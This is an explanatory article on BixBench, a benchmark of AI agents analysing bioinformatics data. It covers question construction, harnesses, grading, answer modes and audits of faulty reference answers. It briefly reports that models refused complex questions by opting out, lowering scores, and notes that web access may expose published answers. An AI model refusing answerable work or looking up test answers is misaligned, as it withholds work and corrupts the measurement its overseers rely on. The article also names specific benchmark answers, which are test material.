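# BixBench: a benchmark of AI agents doing bioinformatics data analysis

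## What BixBench asks of an agent and how it was built

BixBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, for AI systems that analyse biological data. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, and the start-up ScienceMachine released it on 4 March 2025. Every question comes with real data files, and the AI system has to write and run code on them to find the answer. In March 2025, the better of the two models FutureHouse tried got 17% of the questions right. The preprint *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reported that by April 2026 agents had nearly saturated a checked subset of 50 questions, meaning that their scores were almost too high to separate the best systems. The top score on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), a much harder successor, is 0.523 out of 1, posted in October 2026.

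FutureHouse and ScienceMachine, the makers of BixBench, were both building the kind of system it measures. FutureHouse's stated goal is to automate scientific research. ScienceMachine builds an agent called Sam, which connects to a biotech company's databases and searches its experimental data for patterns without manual help, according to Tech.eu's *ScienceMachine raises $3.5M for leading autonomous AI in biotech research* (2025). The start-up's co-founder Lorenzo Sani co-wrote the original BixBench paper with seven others, according to the citation in EnvCommons' *BixBench*, a public implementation of the benchmark.

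Bioinformatics is the use of computation to turn biological measurements into evidence. A sequencing machine produces millions of short strings of letters, which an analyst must process in stages to learn, for example, whether a drug changed how a cell behaves. In *BixBench3*, Koch (2026) describes these stages for one common kind of data. The analyst converts the raw strings into a table of counts per gene, uses the counts to find genes whose activity differs between conditions, and then identifies the biological pathways involved. Algorithms for each stage mostly exist already. According to the DeepAutonomy Team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), the hard part is applying them correctly within a complete analysis, because the meaning of a column determines how to process the data, the processing determines which statistical model fits, and the model's result determines what anyone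 may conclude. An early mistake can spoil the later steps and still leave a final number that looks normal.

A language model cannot do this work on its own, because it only takes in text and produces text. It needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs it on the tasks and collects its answers. The model and its harness together make an agent, which works in a loop. The model writes a few lines of code, the harness runs them and returns the output or error message, and the model uses that to write the next step. On a BixBench question, the agent might begin by listing the files and checking the column names, and reach a statistical test only many steps later. Two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Evaluating an agent therefore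 means evaluating the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so a BixBench score describes a model in a particular harness.

### Why bioinformatics, and what LAB-Bench left out

Most biological research requires laboratory work, where checking an idea can take months. Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) write in *Announcing BixBench* that they chose bioinformatics because it can be separated from physical experiments, so both agents and the tests for them can develop faster. An agent can carry out a real piece of research, from question to conclusion, entirely on a computer. The researchers also note that many tasks in the field are open-ended and ambiguous, with no simple measure of success. This makes bioinformatics a realistic test of research ability, but it also makes exam questions hard to write.

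Before BixBench, FutureHouse built LAB-Bench, which Rodriques (2024) announced in July of that year. It has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. Seven cover finding facts in papers, supplementary files and databases, manipulating DNA and protein sequences, reading figures and tables, and working with laboratory protocols. The eighth has 41 "cloning scenarios", multi-step DNA assembly problems that should each take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. FutureHouse tested the models without tools, but the humans they were compared with could use any software except AI chatbots.

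The multiple-choice format let models rule out unlikely options and guess, a problem Rodriques acknowledged at the time. On the cloning scenarios, some models couldn't work out any of the answers but still beat chance on the questions they chose to answer, because they declined the hard ones and guessed at the easier ones. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) later listed further concessions in *LABBench2*: DNA sequences appeared directly in the prompt instead of in files, and a question about a figure came with that figure alone, when a scientist would have had to find it in a paper.

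None of the eight categories gave a model a dataset to analyse. BixBench fills that gap. Rodriques and colleagues designed it to test whether an agent can understand the nuances of a research question, explore varied data, carry out a multi-step computation and interpret the result in light of the question. Laurent (2026), in *LABBench2*, calls it the first benchmark dedicated to the bioinformatics skills of AI systems. That claim needs some qualification, since Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), in *BixBench3*, place it beside GenoTEX, a 2024 benchmark in which agents also perform short biological data analyses.

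### From an expert's analysis to 296 questions

Rodriques and colleagues recruited bioinformatics experts through professional networks and research institutions, and also contacted researchers who had published relevant papers. They collected real analyses from these experts. This is the benchmark's main strength, because the files are as messy as research files usually are and the analyses address questions that researchers wanted answered. But the collection also reflects which experts the builders could reach. *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), by the company Phylo, lists the benchmark's restriction to selected domains as a key limitation.

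FutureHouse packaged each analysis as a capsule containing a research hypothesis or question, the input data, the code of the expert's analysis, a short summary of the findings, and a true-or-false verdict on whether the data support the hypothesis. EnvCommons reports that the capsule data in its implementation total about 5.9 GB. The code and the findings reveal the answers, so anyone who reruns the benchmark has to keep them away from the agent. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses BixBench material, does this by exporting only permitted input files and leaving out the expert's notebook and every field that contains an answer.

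Next came the questions, and here FutureHouse used a language model. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the record of an expert's analysis and prompted it to write several questions about it. This is quick and cheap, and it ties each question to a computation that somebody has actually performed. It also carries a risk that is easy to overlook. A writer with the expert's code in view knows every setting the expert used, and can easily leave one out of the question because the code already makes it plain. The agent never sees the code. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the two models that FutureHouse then tested. Having drafted the questions might in principle have favoured it, but at 17% it cannot have gained much.)

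Analysts then reviewed the model's drafts for appropriateness and approved, edited or rejected each one. This presumably removed many bad questions, but reading a question next to its answer is a weaker check than trying to answer it. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. Rodriques and colleagues describe no step in which a second analyst worked from the data alone, though they plan to make a comparison with human bioinformaticians later. For its own benchmark, described in *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), Anthropic had up to five experts attempt each question from scratch.

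Finally, a language model filtered out duplicates, leaving 296 questions on 53 capsules, with three to eight per capsule and an average of 5.6. Asking several questions about one capsule gets more use out of an analysis that was hard to obtain and tests different points in it. But the questions on a capsule share their data and often their early steps, so an agent that mixes up the treated and untreated samples at the start may get all of them wrong. The 296 questions therefore provide less independent information than 296 unrelated questions would. FutureHouse has since revised the set, and its public version now has 205 questions.

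The draft questions came with multiple-choice options, but FutureHouse intended them mainly for open-answer mode, in which the agent must answer without seeing the options. LAB-Bench makes the reason clear, since an agent is unlikely to guess an answer such as a gene count without options to choose from. Software or a second model then compares the agent's answer with the reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct.

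### One expert's choices become the right answer

The reference answer comes from one analysis by one expert. Anthropic points out that grading the conclusion lets the agent choose its own method, which suits a field with many valid methods, but that the conclusion itself depends on one scientist's subjective choices. In noisy data, small choices can reverse a finding. Anthropic's example is metformin, a diabetes drug that works for some patients and not for others. A 2011 paper reported a genetic variant that predicts who responds. A year later, the Diabetes Prevention Program tested the same variant in people with pre-diabetes and found no effect, while a 2012 analysis that pooled five groups of patients found an effect, but a smaller one than first reported. The reference answer to a question about this variant would therefore depend on which study the question was based on.

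An invented example shows the same thing and is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a capsule asks whether a drug changes gene activity in cultured cells. The data file gives counts for 12 genes (a real file would have around 20,000) in three untreated and three treated samples. A higher count means a more active gene. The counts here are already comparable between samples. In practice, the analyst first corrects for how deeply the machine read each sample, a step called normalisation.

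| Gene | Untreated samples | Treated samples | Total | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180, 220, 200 | 350, 410, 380 | 1,740 | 0.001 |
| B | 90, 84, 96 | 64, 48, 56 | 438 | 0.004 |
| C | 50, 62, 38 | 84, 116, 100 | 450 | 0.012 |
| D | 79, 61, 70 | 101, 89, 113 | 513 | 0.023 |
| E | 130, 170, 150 | 117, 87, 102 | 756 | 0.029 |
| F | 120, 105, 135 | 162, 122, 142 | 786 | 0.20 |
| G | 70, 90, 80 | 96, 76, 86 | 498 | 0.50 |
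| H | 216, 204, 210 | 212, 220, 204 | 1,266 | 0.75 |
| I | 5, 3, 7 | 8, 6, 4 | 33 | 0.57 |
| J | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 5, 1 | 15 | 0.48 |
| K | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 6 | not tested |
| L | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | not tested |

The expert first filters out every gene with a total count below 10, because genes with almost no counts cannot show a reliable difference. This removes K and L and leaves ten genes.

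The next step is the differential-expression test, which checks whether each gene's activity differs between the two conditions. The p-values in the table come from an ordinary t-test, which compares the difference between the two averages with the scatter within each group. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. Analysts normally use a dedicated package such as DESeq2, but the logic is similar.

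If a drug did nothing, testing 20,000 genes with a cut-off of 0.05 would still flag about 1,000 of them. Analysts usually apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported genes at or below 5%. The analyst ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank *k* a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The analyst then finds the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit, and reports all the genes up to that rank.

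With ten genes, the limit rises by 0.005 with each rank. Gene C, at rank 3, passes because its p-value of 0.012 is below its limit of 0.015. Gene D fails because 0.023 is above 0.020, and so do gene E, with 0.029 against a limit of 0.025, and every gene after it. The expert therefore reports three significant genes, and that number becomes the reference answer.

Now an agent analyses the same file in the same way, except that it drops genes with a total below 50 instead of 10. This also removes genes I and J. Neither was close to significant, but removing them leaves eight tests instead of ten, which raises every limit.

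| Gene | p-value | Limit with 10 genes | Limit with 8 genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.00625 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0125 |
| C | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.01875 |
| D | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| E | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.03125 |

D and E now pass, F still fails, and the agent answers 5. Either threshold is defensible, because the lower one keeps rarely active genes and the higher one avoids testing genes whose activity is too low to be informative. A third analyst might count only genes whose average at least doubled or halved, which is also a common rule, and would answer 1 under either filter because only gene C qualifies.

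A question might ask "How many genes are significantly differentially expressed at a false discovery rate of 5%?" without saying whether to remove genes with low counts first. An agent that makes a different choice from the reference analysis, and so gets a different number, receives no credit, the same as an agent that never opened the file. Phylo found unstated choices like this in some real BixBench questions, and also found some reference answers that rested on flawed analyses. Adding "after removing genes with fewer than 10 counts in total" would fix the example question, but the agent would then follow an instruction instead of using its judgement. Each such fix makes the grading fairer but the task slightly less open-ended, and FutureHouse wanted to test open-ended analysis. *PersonaScienceBench* keeps whatever variables, methods and adjustments the original questions specify, so the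 agent makes only the decisions those questions leave open.

Later benchmarks have tried other ways to handle valid analyses that give different answers. Koch and colleagues prescribe the methods for every analysis in BixBench3, because a valid alternative could otherwise earn a low score. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes 129 genomics problems, each designed so that reasonable differences in analysis still lead to an accepted number. In BioMysteryBench, Anthropic asks for facts about the samples, such as which gene was switched off before the measurement, so that the answer doesn't depend on an analyst's preferences.

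## Running an agent and grading its answers

FutureHouse runs BixBench inside a container, a packaged copy of an operating system with its software already installed. The container includes all the bioinformatics packages that the questions require. These packages often depend on particular versions of one another, and Rodriques and colleagues did not want installation problems to limit the scores. The drawback is that BixBench does not test installation, which is part of an analyst's real work.

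The contents of the container still affect the score, so a low score can mean that a file was missing. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports that agents without web access went wrong mainly when they lacked pathway data, organism annotations, or resources related to the specialist tools BUSCO and PhyKIT.

The documentation for FutureHouse's *Finch*, the agent behind the 2025 results, describes an agent that works in a Jupyter notebook. This is a document made of short blocks of code, each with its output underneath. Finch can write the code in Python, R or Bash. FutureHouse built it on Aviary, its own framework for agents, which FutureHouse had already used for LAB-Bench tasks. On the gene-count question from the previous section, a run would go roughly like this:

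1. The harness starts the container, makes the capsule's input files available and gives the agent the question.
2. The agent lists the files, opens the table of counts and works out which columns hold the treated samples.
3. The agent writes a block of code that removes the rarely active genes. The harness runs it and returns the output.
4. If the code fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* lists typical causes, such as a missing column, sample names that do not match or an empty intermediate result.
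5. The agent tests each gene, applies the correction for multiple tests, counts the significant genes and submits the number.

A threshold of 50 in step 3 causes no error, so the agent gets no sign that its answer will differ from the reference answer.

Other harnesses organise the work differently. EnvCommons gives the agent a command line, tools for searching and editing files, and a "submit_answer" tool that sends the answer for grading. It lists four bioinformatics programs in its container (samtools, bcftools, bedtools and tabix) for handling sequence data and genome positions. Harbor Hub, a registry of runnable benchmarks, has two packages of the same 205 tasks, "bixbench" and "bixbench-cli". Edison Scientific's *Introducing Edison Analysis* presents Finch's successor as a major evolution that still works by updating notebooks. Anyone who reports a BixBench score should therefore say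 which harness and container produced it.

### How the grader decides

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested their own agent on BixBench. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, they report that the original procedure used a language model to compare each open answer with the reference answer and mark it right or wrong. EnvCommons uses a language model only where simpler checks fail. Its implementation uses one of two graders for each question, and both give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

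The string grader gives the agent the point if its answer matches the reference answer as text, ignoring capital letters. Otherwise, gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. In the gene-count example, the reference answer is 3, so "3" passes the text check. "Three genes" fails it, but the model should accept it as equivalent. The agent that used the higher threshold submits "5", which fails both checks.

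The range grader accepts a number close enough to the reference answer. This suits quantities such as odds ratios, where rounding or a different software version can change the last digit. EnvCommons describes the tolerance as "distractor-based", where distractors are the wrong options in the multiple-choice version of the question. It does not give the formula, but suppose an answer passes if it is within half the distance from the reference answer to the nearest distractor. If the reference gene count is 3 and the agent answers 5, the answer fails with distractors of 1, 5 and 8, because the tolerance is 1. It passes with distractors of 12, 20 and 40, because the tolerance is 4.5. Under a rule like this, the grade would depend partly on numbers that the agent never sees in open-answer mode.

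Although the language-model judge is a fallback, it grades 20 of the 50 questions in the checked subset, according to K-Dense, a company that sells a research agent. A text match grades 17 and a numeric range grades 13. Projects also use different judges. *PersonaScienceBench* uses GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger OpenAI model than gpt-5-mini, for all its model-based grading, so the two projects could mark the same borderline answer differently.

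### Three answer modes

Open-answer mode is the closest to real research, because scientists don't have four possible results to choose from. UK AISI, a British government body that tests AI models, relies more on open-ended questions for a similar reason, and also to avoid guessing by elimination, which was seen in LAB-Bench. But grading an open answer only checks whether the final result agrees with the expert's.

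The two multiple-choice modes add a step after the analysis. According to Weidener and colleagues, in the original procedure the agent finishes its notebook and writes an open answer. A second language model then reads the notebook, the answer and the list of options, and chooses one of the options. In their own test, they withheld the notebook from the second model, so their multiple-choice scores are not strictly comparable with FutureHouse's.

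For one question in their published results, the grade depended on the mode. The question asks for the odds ratio relating healthcare workers' expected contact with patients to the severity of their COVID-19, and the reference answer is the range 0.74 to 0.77. The agent calculated 0.8359, which is wrong in open-answer mode. When the options included an opt-out, the second model chose "insufficient information", which is also wrong. Without the opt-out, it chose 0.74 to 0.77, probably because that was the closest option, so the agent received credit for a result it had not found.

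Over the whole benchmark, the same agent scored 48.8% in open-answer mode, 55.1% with the opt-out and 64.4% without it. The last score is 15.6 points higher than the first. If the second model matched every correct open answer to the right option, it also picked the right option for about 30% of the questions the agent had got wrong (15.6 out of 51.2). Random guesses among four options would be right 25% of the time, so most of the gain may be luck.

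The opt-out removes the pressure to guess, but Weidener and colleagues argue that this mode may partly measure aversion to risk. A scientist is often right to say that the data do not settle a question, but every BixBench question has a reference answer, and opting out earns nothing. A cautious agent can therefore score below one that guesses blindly, even if most of the few answers it gives are correct. For example, an agent that opts out of 70 questions in 100 and gets 20 of the other 30 right scores 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

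### The results of March 2025

FutureHouse tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o in the same agent. In open-answer mode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 17% of the 296 questions right and GPT-4o got 9%. Both models are now long out of date, so these figures are useful mainly as a baseline for measuring progress.

Later accounts give somewhat higher figures for the original study, with Phylo reporting about 21% and the April 2026 preprint on the checked subset reporting about 17% to 21%. Neither explains why its figures differ from those in FutureHouse's announcement. Weidener and colleagues report 21% as GPT-4o's score in multiple-choice mode with the opt-out, so the later accounts may have confused the two modes, or the higher figure may come from a later rerun. For the open-answer results at launch, 17% and 9% are the figures to use because they come from the people who ran the test.

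For the multiple-choice modes, Rodriques and colleagues describe the results only in words. With the opt-out, both models did worse than random, which the researchers attribute to a tendency to refuse complex questions. Without it, both were marginally above random. Weidener and colleagues supply figures:

| Mode | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 17% | 9% |
| Multiple choice with opt-out | 25% | 21% |
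| Multiple choice without opt-out | 40% | 33% |

These figures do not quite match the verbal description. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was level with chance when it had the opt-out. If a random guesser could also pick the opt-out, chance would fall to 20%, and both models would be above it. Without the opt-out, 40% looks like more than a marginal lead over 25%.

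That 40% should be compared with what the models scored from recall alone, rather than with chance. FutureHouse measured this baseline by testing the models without any analysis, and the agents' scores without the opt-out were close to it. A model can beat chance without opening a file if it remembers the published finding or knows enough biology to discard an implausible option. The options can also give hints. One question asks for a p-value and offers 0.0341, 0.0478, 0.0 and 0.1205. The correct answer, 0.0, stands out from the others because software often displays an extremely small p-value that way.

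The baseline therefore shows how much of a score could have come from something other than data analysis. If a model scored 37% from recall and 40% after hours of computation (invented figures), the computation would have added three percentage points. The real scores were so close to the baseline that the 2025 results without the opt-out provide very little evidence of whether either model could analyse data. The 17% score in open-answer mode is low, but it is better evidence because guessing rarely works there.

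### Voting over ten runs, and banning plots

FutureHouse tried two changes to raise the scores. The first was majority voting, in which the agent analysed each capsule ten times in parallel and the most common multiple-choice answer became its final one. Voting did not help overall. When the agent could opt out by choosing "insufficient information", voting lowered scores moderately, and the drop grew with the number of votes. The researchers thought this was probably because opt-out answers accumulated.

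Some invented probabilities show how this happens. Suppose that on each question an agent either finds the right answer or opts out. It is right in 60% of runs on question 1, 40% on question 2, and 30% on question 3. With three runs, the vote goes to the right answer if at least two runs find it. The probability of this on question 2 is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, or about 35%. With ten runs, a tie is possible, and a coin toss settles it.

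| Question | One run | Vote over 3 runs | Vote over 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 2 | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 3 | 30% | 22% | 10% |
| Average | 43% | 41% | 37% |

Voting helps on question 1, where the right answer is already the most frequent, and hurts on the other two, where opting out is the most frequent response. An agent that opts out on most questions will therefore score lower overall with voting, and its score will fall further as the number of votes rises.

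Without the opt-out, the wrong answers may be spread over several options. Suppose the other 60% of answers to question 2 are split among three wrong options, at 20% each. The right answer is then the most common at 40%, and a vote over three runs, with ties settled at random, picks it 45% of the time. But runs of the same model tend to make the same mistake. If 50% of runs mislabel the samples in the same way and choose the same wrong option, adding votes makes that option more likely to win. FutureHouse's flat result without the opt-out would fit a mixture of questions where voting helped and where it hurt.

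The second change was to prompt the agent not to produce plots or any other images. Bioinformaticians look at plots constantly, but in early experiments FutureHouse noticed that plots seemed to confuse the models. The researchers thought the models might do better with the underlying numbers or text. They report that performance improved moderately, but give no figures for either experiment.

### What the low scores could not explain

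The plot experiment changed only an instruction in the harness, and this changed the score, so the 17% depended on the harness as well as on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FutureHouse tried various environments, prompts and model settings to get the best performance it could, but another harness might have done better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o is easier to interpret because both ran in the same agent, although prompts can suit one model better than another.

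Treating 17% as the agent's success rate on fair questions assumes that a competent analyst could have reached all 296 reference answers from the questions and data alone. If 30% of the questions had been impossible to answer as written, the agent's success rate on the rest would have been 24% (17 out of every 70). Phylo and Weidener et al. later found faults in some questions, but in March 2025 nobody outside FutureHouse and ScienceMachine had a measure of how common those faults were.

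Having human experts attempt the same questions would have helped settle this. A score of 17% would look different if bioinformaticians working independently from the data had reached the reference answer on 60% of the questions than if they had reached it on 95%. FutureHouse reported no human baseline at launch, and no published one seems to have appeared since. In January 2026, Weidener and colleagues asked for human baselines or independent re-analyses on at least some of the tasks. Phylo compared agents with scientists in February 2026, but on 15 tasks from its own new benchmark, where senior pharmaceutical scientists scored 68.5 and junior scientists 48.5.

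*ABC-Bench (2026)*, a biosecurity benchmark of agents' biological skills, recruited biologists for such a baseline. Each had a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and at least two years of Python. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. They were not allowed to use AI, and the researchers checked for it by reviewing screenshots and comparing submissions with answers from AI models. At that rate, one human attempt at each of the 205 questions in BixBench's current public set would cost $41,000. Checking whether experts agree would take at least two attempts per question.

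## Judging whether a score can be trusted and compared

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (23 April 2026) lists BixBench scores of 80.5% for GPT-5.5 and 74.0% for GPT-5.4. Ten weeks earlier, Phylo had measured 38.5% for an agent built on GPT-5.2. OpenAI notes that both of its models ran at the "xhigh" reasoning setting in a research environment, but does not name the question set, answer mode, harness or number of runs. Without those details, a reader can't tell how much of the difference from Phylo's score comes from better models and how much from a different test.

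Anyone comparing two BixBench scores should check:

- The question set. Three are in use: the original 296 questions, the revised 205 and Phylo's 50. The agents that Phylo tested scored 23 to 37 points higher on the 50 than on the 205.
- The answer mode. Multiple choice without an opt-out added 15.6 points for Weidener and colleagues' agent.
- The harness, including any skill files, which are written instructions for recurring kinds of analysis. In one harness, GPT-5.4 scored 42.4% without skill files and 79.0% with them.
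- Web access. It lets an agent fetch a missing database, but it may also lead the agent to the published answers.
- The number of runs and the time limit. mirrorphysics, in *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence*, points out that a limit of five minutes per question may change the result.
- Who ran the test. Most of the 2026 scores come from companies or teams testing their own agents.

Readers can sometimes work out from a score how many questions were used. Phylo says only that it used the full benchmark, but its top score of 52.2% matches 107 correct answers out of 205, and no whole number out of 296 rounds to 52.2%. It is harder to tell for OpenAI's scores of 74.0% and 80.5%, because a single run on 205 questions cannot give the first and a single run on 296 cannot give the second. Both scores could come from three runs on the 205 questions, but they could also come from four runs on Phylo's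 50, where other agents had already scored higher.

### From 296 questions to 205

FutureHouse's BixBench page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists 205 rows and was last updated on 1 October 2025. FutureHouse does not seem to have published a reason for dropping 91 questions, and it may have dropped them before that date. It probably removed faulty or repetitive questions, but this is a guess.

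The cuts seem to have removed questions from within capsules. At launch, every capsule had at least three questions, but the breakdown by field in the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* now includes two capsules with only two questions each. The breakdown adds up to 54 capsules, although the report's text gives the total as 61. K-Dense's results include a question numbered bix-61-q5, so 61 may be the highest capsule number and not the count.

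Dropping questions can raise a score even if the agent stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 17% in March 2025 was about 50 correct answers out of 296. If it had got all 91 dropped questions wrong, the same 50 answers would be 24% of the remaining 205. The cut alone could not have raised the score further, so it explains little of a rise to 74%.

### Phylo's audit

Phylo sells Biomni Lab, a research agent for biologists. In February 2026 it ran Biomni Lab and three other agents on the 205 questions, and the best got only about half of them right. Phylo's users were telling it that agents helped in their daily work, so the company looked into the failures and found three causes.

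Sometimes the agent lacked biological knowledge, such as how to read gene-essentiality scores, which measure how badly cells do without a gene. In DepMap, a large public dataset, a more negative score means that cells need the gene more, so an agent that reads the scale backwards picks the wrong genes.

Other questions left out information the agent needed. Some asked about "benign" samples without saying whether to include those labelled "Likely Benign". If 60 of 200 samples were marked Benign and another 50 Likely Benign (invented figures), the benign share would be 30% or 55%, and the agent would have to guess which the expert had calculated.

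Finally, some reference answers were wrong. In one case, the expert had run DESeq2 on already-normalised data. DESeq2 needs raw counts because it does its own normalisation and uses the size of the counts to estimate how noisy they are. A rise from 10 to 20 could easily be chance, while a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 is much less likely to be chance. If earlier processing has shrunk the thousands to tens, DESeq2's noise estimate will be wrong. An agent that noticed the problem and handled it properly would get a different answer and receive no credit.

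Phylo then built BixBench-Verified-50 by sampling questions from the full benchmark, removing some of the faulty ones, and rewording or correcting others with the help of domain experts. It deliberately kept questions where a competent expert should be able to fill in the missing details. According to Phylo's dataset card, the set has 50 questions on 33 capsules, and 17 of the questions are revised. Some revisions name the tool or method behind the reference answer, which also makes the question easier.

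All four agents scored much higher on this set:

| Agent | 205 questions | Verified-50 | Highest score the 17 revisions could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 68% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 62% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% | 60% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% | 59% |

### What the higher scores prove

Phylo took the rise as confirmation that a meaningful portion of the failures came from the benchmark and not the agents. This is probably right, but the size of the rise does not measure the share of faulty questions, because Phylo chose which questions to keep.

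The last column of the table shows the problem. It assumes that an agent got all 17 revised questions right and did as well on the other 33 as on the full benchmark. For Biomni Lab, that makes 17 plus 52.2% of 33, or about 34 out of 50. Its actual score was 20 points higher. To reach 88.7%, it must have got at least 83% of the unrevised questions right, so these were much easier for it than the average BixBench question. (For Claude Code and the GPT-5.2 agent, the excess is small enough to be chance.)

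Phylo's removal of impossible questions may explain why the unrevised ones were easier, but the sample may also have contained easier questions from the start. Phylo does not say how many questions it drew or removed. It also does not report running the agents on the same 50 questions in their original wording, which would have shown how much the revisions contributed.

Phylo also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent that came first, and it both chose the questions and corrected the answers. After the revision, Biomni Lab's lead over Edison Analysis barely changed, from 9.8 to 10.7 points, but its lead over Claude Code grew from 12.7 to 23.4. If the reviewers looked mainly at questions that Biomni Lab had failed, they would have fixed the faults that lowered its score and missed some that lowered its rivals' scores. Phylo does not say whether the reviewers saw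 the agents' answers. It did publish a sheet with the old and new version of every question and the reason for each change, so others can check its decisions.

A second audit supports the main finding. The DeepAutonomy Team, which develops the agent Bioinfoysis, reviewed all 205 questions by hand and with the agent's help, and modified 67 of them. In one capsule, the file of chromosome lengths labelled "Zebra Finch" is identical to the file for the jackdaw, so an analysis can mix two species without raising an error. For a question about COVID-19 severity, the reference code used each participant's worst adverse event of any kind, including injection-site reactions. Some other reference answers can only be reproduced with old versions of software or pathway databases.

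The two audits changed similar shares of their questions, 34% of Phylo's 50 and 33% of the 205. These shares are only roughly comparable because Phylo's leaves out the questions Phylo removed.

### The scores that followed

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, a week before GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes the model's BixBench result as "leading performance among models with published scores" but doesn't name the question set or harness. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* places GPT-Rosalind 7.3 points below Bioinfoysis's own 82.4%, which gives 75.1%, or 154 of the 205 questions. Bioinfoysis used the model Kimi K2.6, and its score, from September 2026, seems to be the highest published on the revised set.

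K-Dense reported that its own agent scored 45 out of 50 on BixBench-Verified-50. The April 2026 preprint *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* tested three models with skill files. Without web access, Claude Opus 4.7 got 42 right and GPT-5.4 got 44. GPT-5.5 got 49, but it had web access and an extra collection of skills, so the preprint does not show how much of GPT-5.5's lead came from the model. The preprint's listing gives no affiliation for its one author, X. Zhang, so readers cannot check for a commercial interest.

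GPT-5.5 missed only one question. The agent correlated two sets of numbers, using the DepMap scores as they appear in the file, and chose the gene CCND1. Getting the reference answer requires reversing the sign of the scores, so that a higher number means a more essential gene. K-Dense's agent also answered CCND1 on what appears to be the same question, where the reference answer is CDKN1A.

Suppose a question asks which gene's activity has the most negative correlation with essentiality. Gene X has a correlation of −0.5 with the raw score, and gene Y has +0.4, so the answer is X. Reversing the score's sign changes the correlations to +0.5 for X and −0.4 for Y, so the answer becomes Y.

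The preprint calls this "not a clear analytical failure", and the DeepAutonomy Team also says the question leaves the sign convention open. Phylo, however, counts misreading the direction of essentiality scores as missing knowledge. Phylo's position is stronger if the question asks about essentiality, because a biologist who knows the dataset knows that a negative score marks an essential gene. Still, one added sentence about the sign would have removed the ambiguity.

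Navarro, Torrens-Fontanals and colleagues (2026), in *Speak to a Protein*, ran GPT-5.4 in a harness built mainly for studying protein structures. It scored 78.5% on the verified set, averaged over repeated runs. They note as a limitation that Phylo released the set in a blog post and not in a peer-reviewed venue. Together with the other results, this gives an unusually wide range of scores for one model:

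| GPT-5.4 in | Question set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bioinfoysis, no skill files | 205 | 42.4% |
| Bioinfoysis, 30 general skill files | 205 | 60.0% |
| Bioinfoysis, all 78 skill files | 205 | 79.0% |
| OpenAI's research environment | Not stated | 74.0% |
| *Speak to a Protein* | Verified-50 | 78.5% |
| The April preprint's set-up | Verified-50 | 88.0% |

No BixBench scores for models released in autumn 2026 seem to be public. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, which describes a later version of that model, reports results on four other benchmarks instead. Edison Scientific lists scores of 0.470 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.488 for Grok 4.6 on the harder BixBench3. Several of BixBench's makers now work at Edison, which has described BixBench as an "initial but still somewhat lacking foray" into testing bioinformatics.

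### Why scores doubled in ten weeks

GPT-5.2 scored 38.5% in February, and GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% in April. The difference could come from the model, the harness, the grader, corrected questions or exposure to the published answers.

The choice of model probably explains only a small part of the difference between scores. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 6.5 points, and in Bioinfoysis, three models from different companies scored within 5.4 points of one another. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* also lists an agent with GPT-5.2 at 69.8%, while the same model scored 38.5% in Phylo's test. The model cannot explain that 31-point gap, though the report took the 69.8% figure from an earlier evaluation and does not describe the set-up.

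The evidence is strongest for the harness. Removing all the skill files from Bioinfoysis lowered GPT-5.4's score by 36.6 points. Removing its memory, a stored record of the files, sample filters and results from earlier steps, lowered the score by 22.4 points. Without that record, a later step may repeat an analysis with different settings or report an approximate number. Fixing the plan at the start, so the agent could not revise it after seeing the data, lowered the score by 6.8 points. *SciAgent-Skills*, an open-source collection of skill files, raised the score on the verified set from 65% to 92%, according to its developers. But Phylo also measured 65% for Claude Code, so the developers' comparison may combine two different test set-ups.

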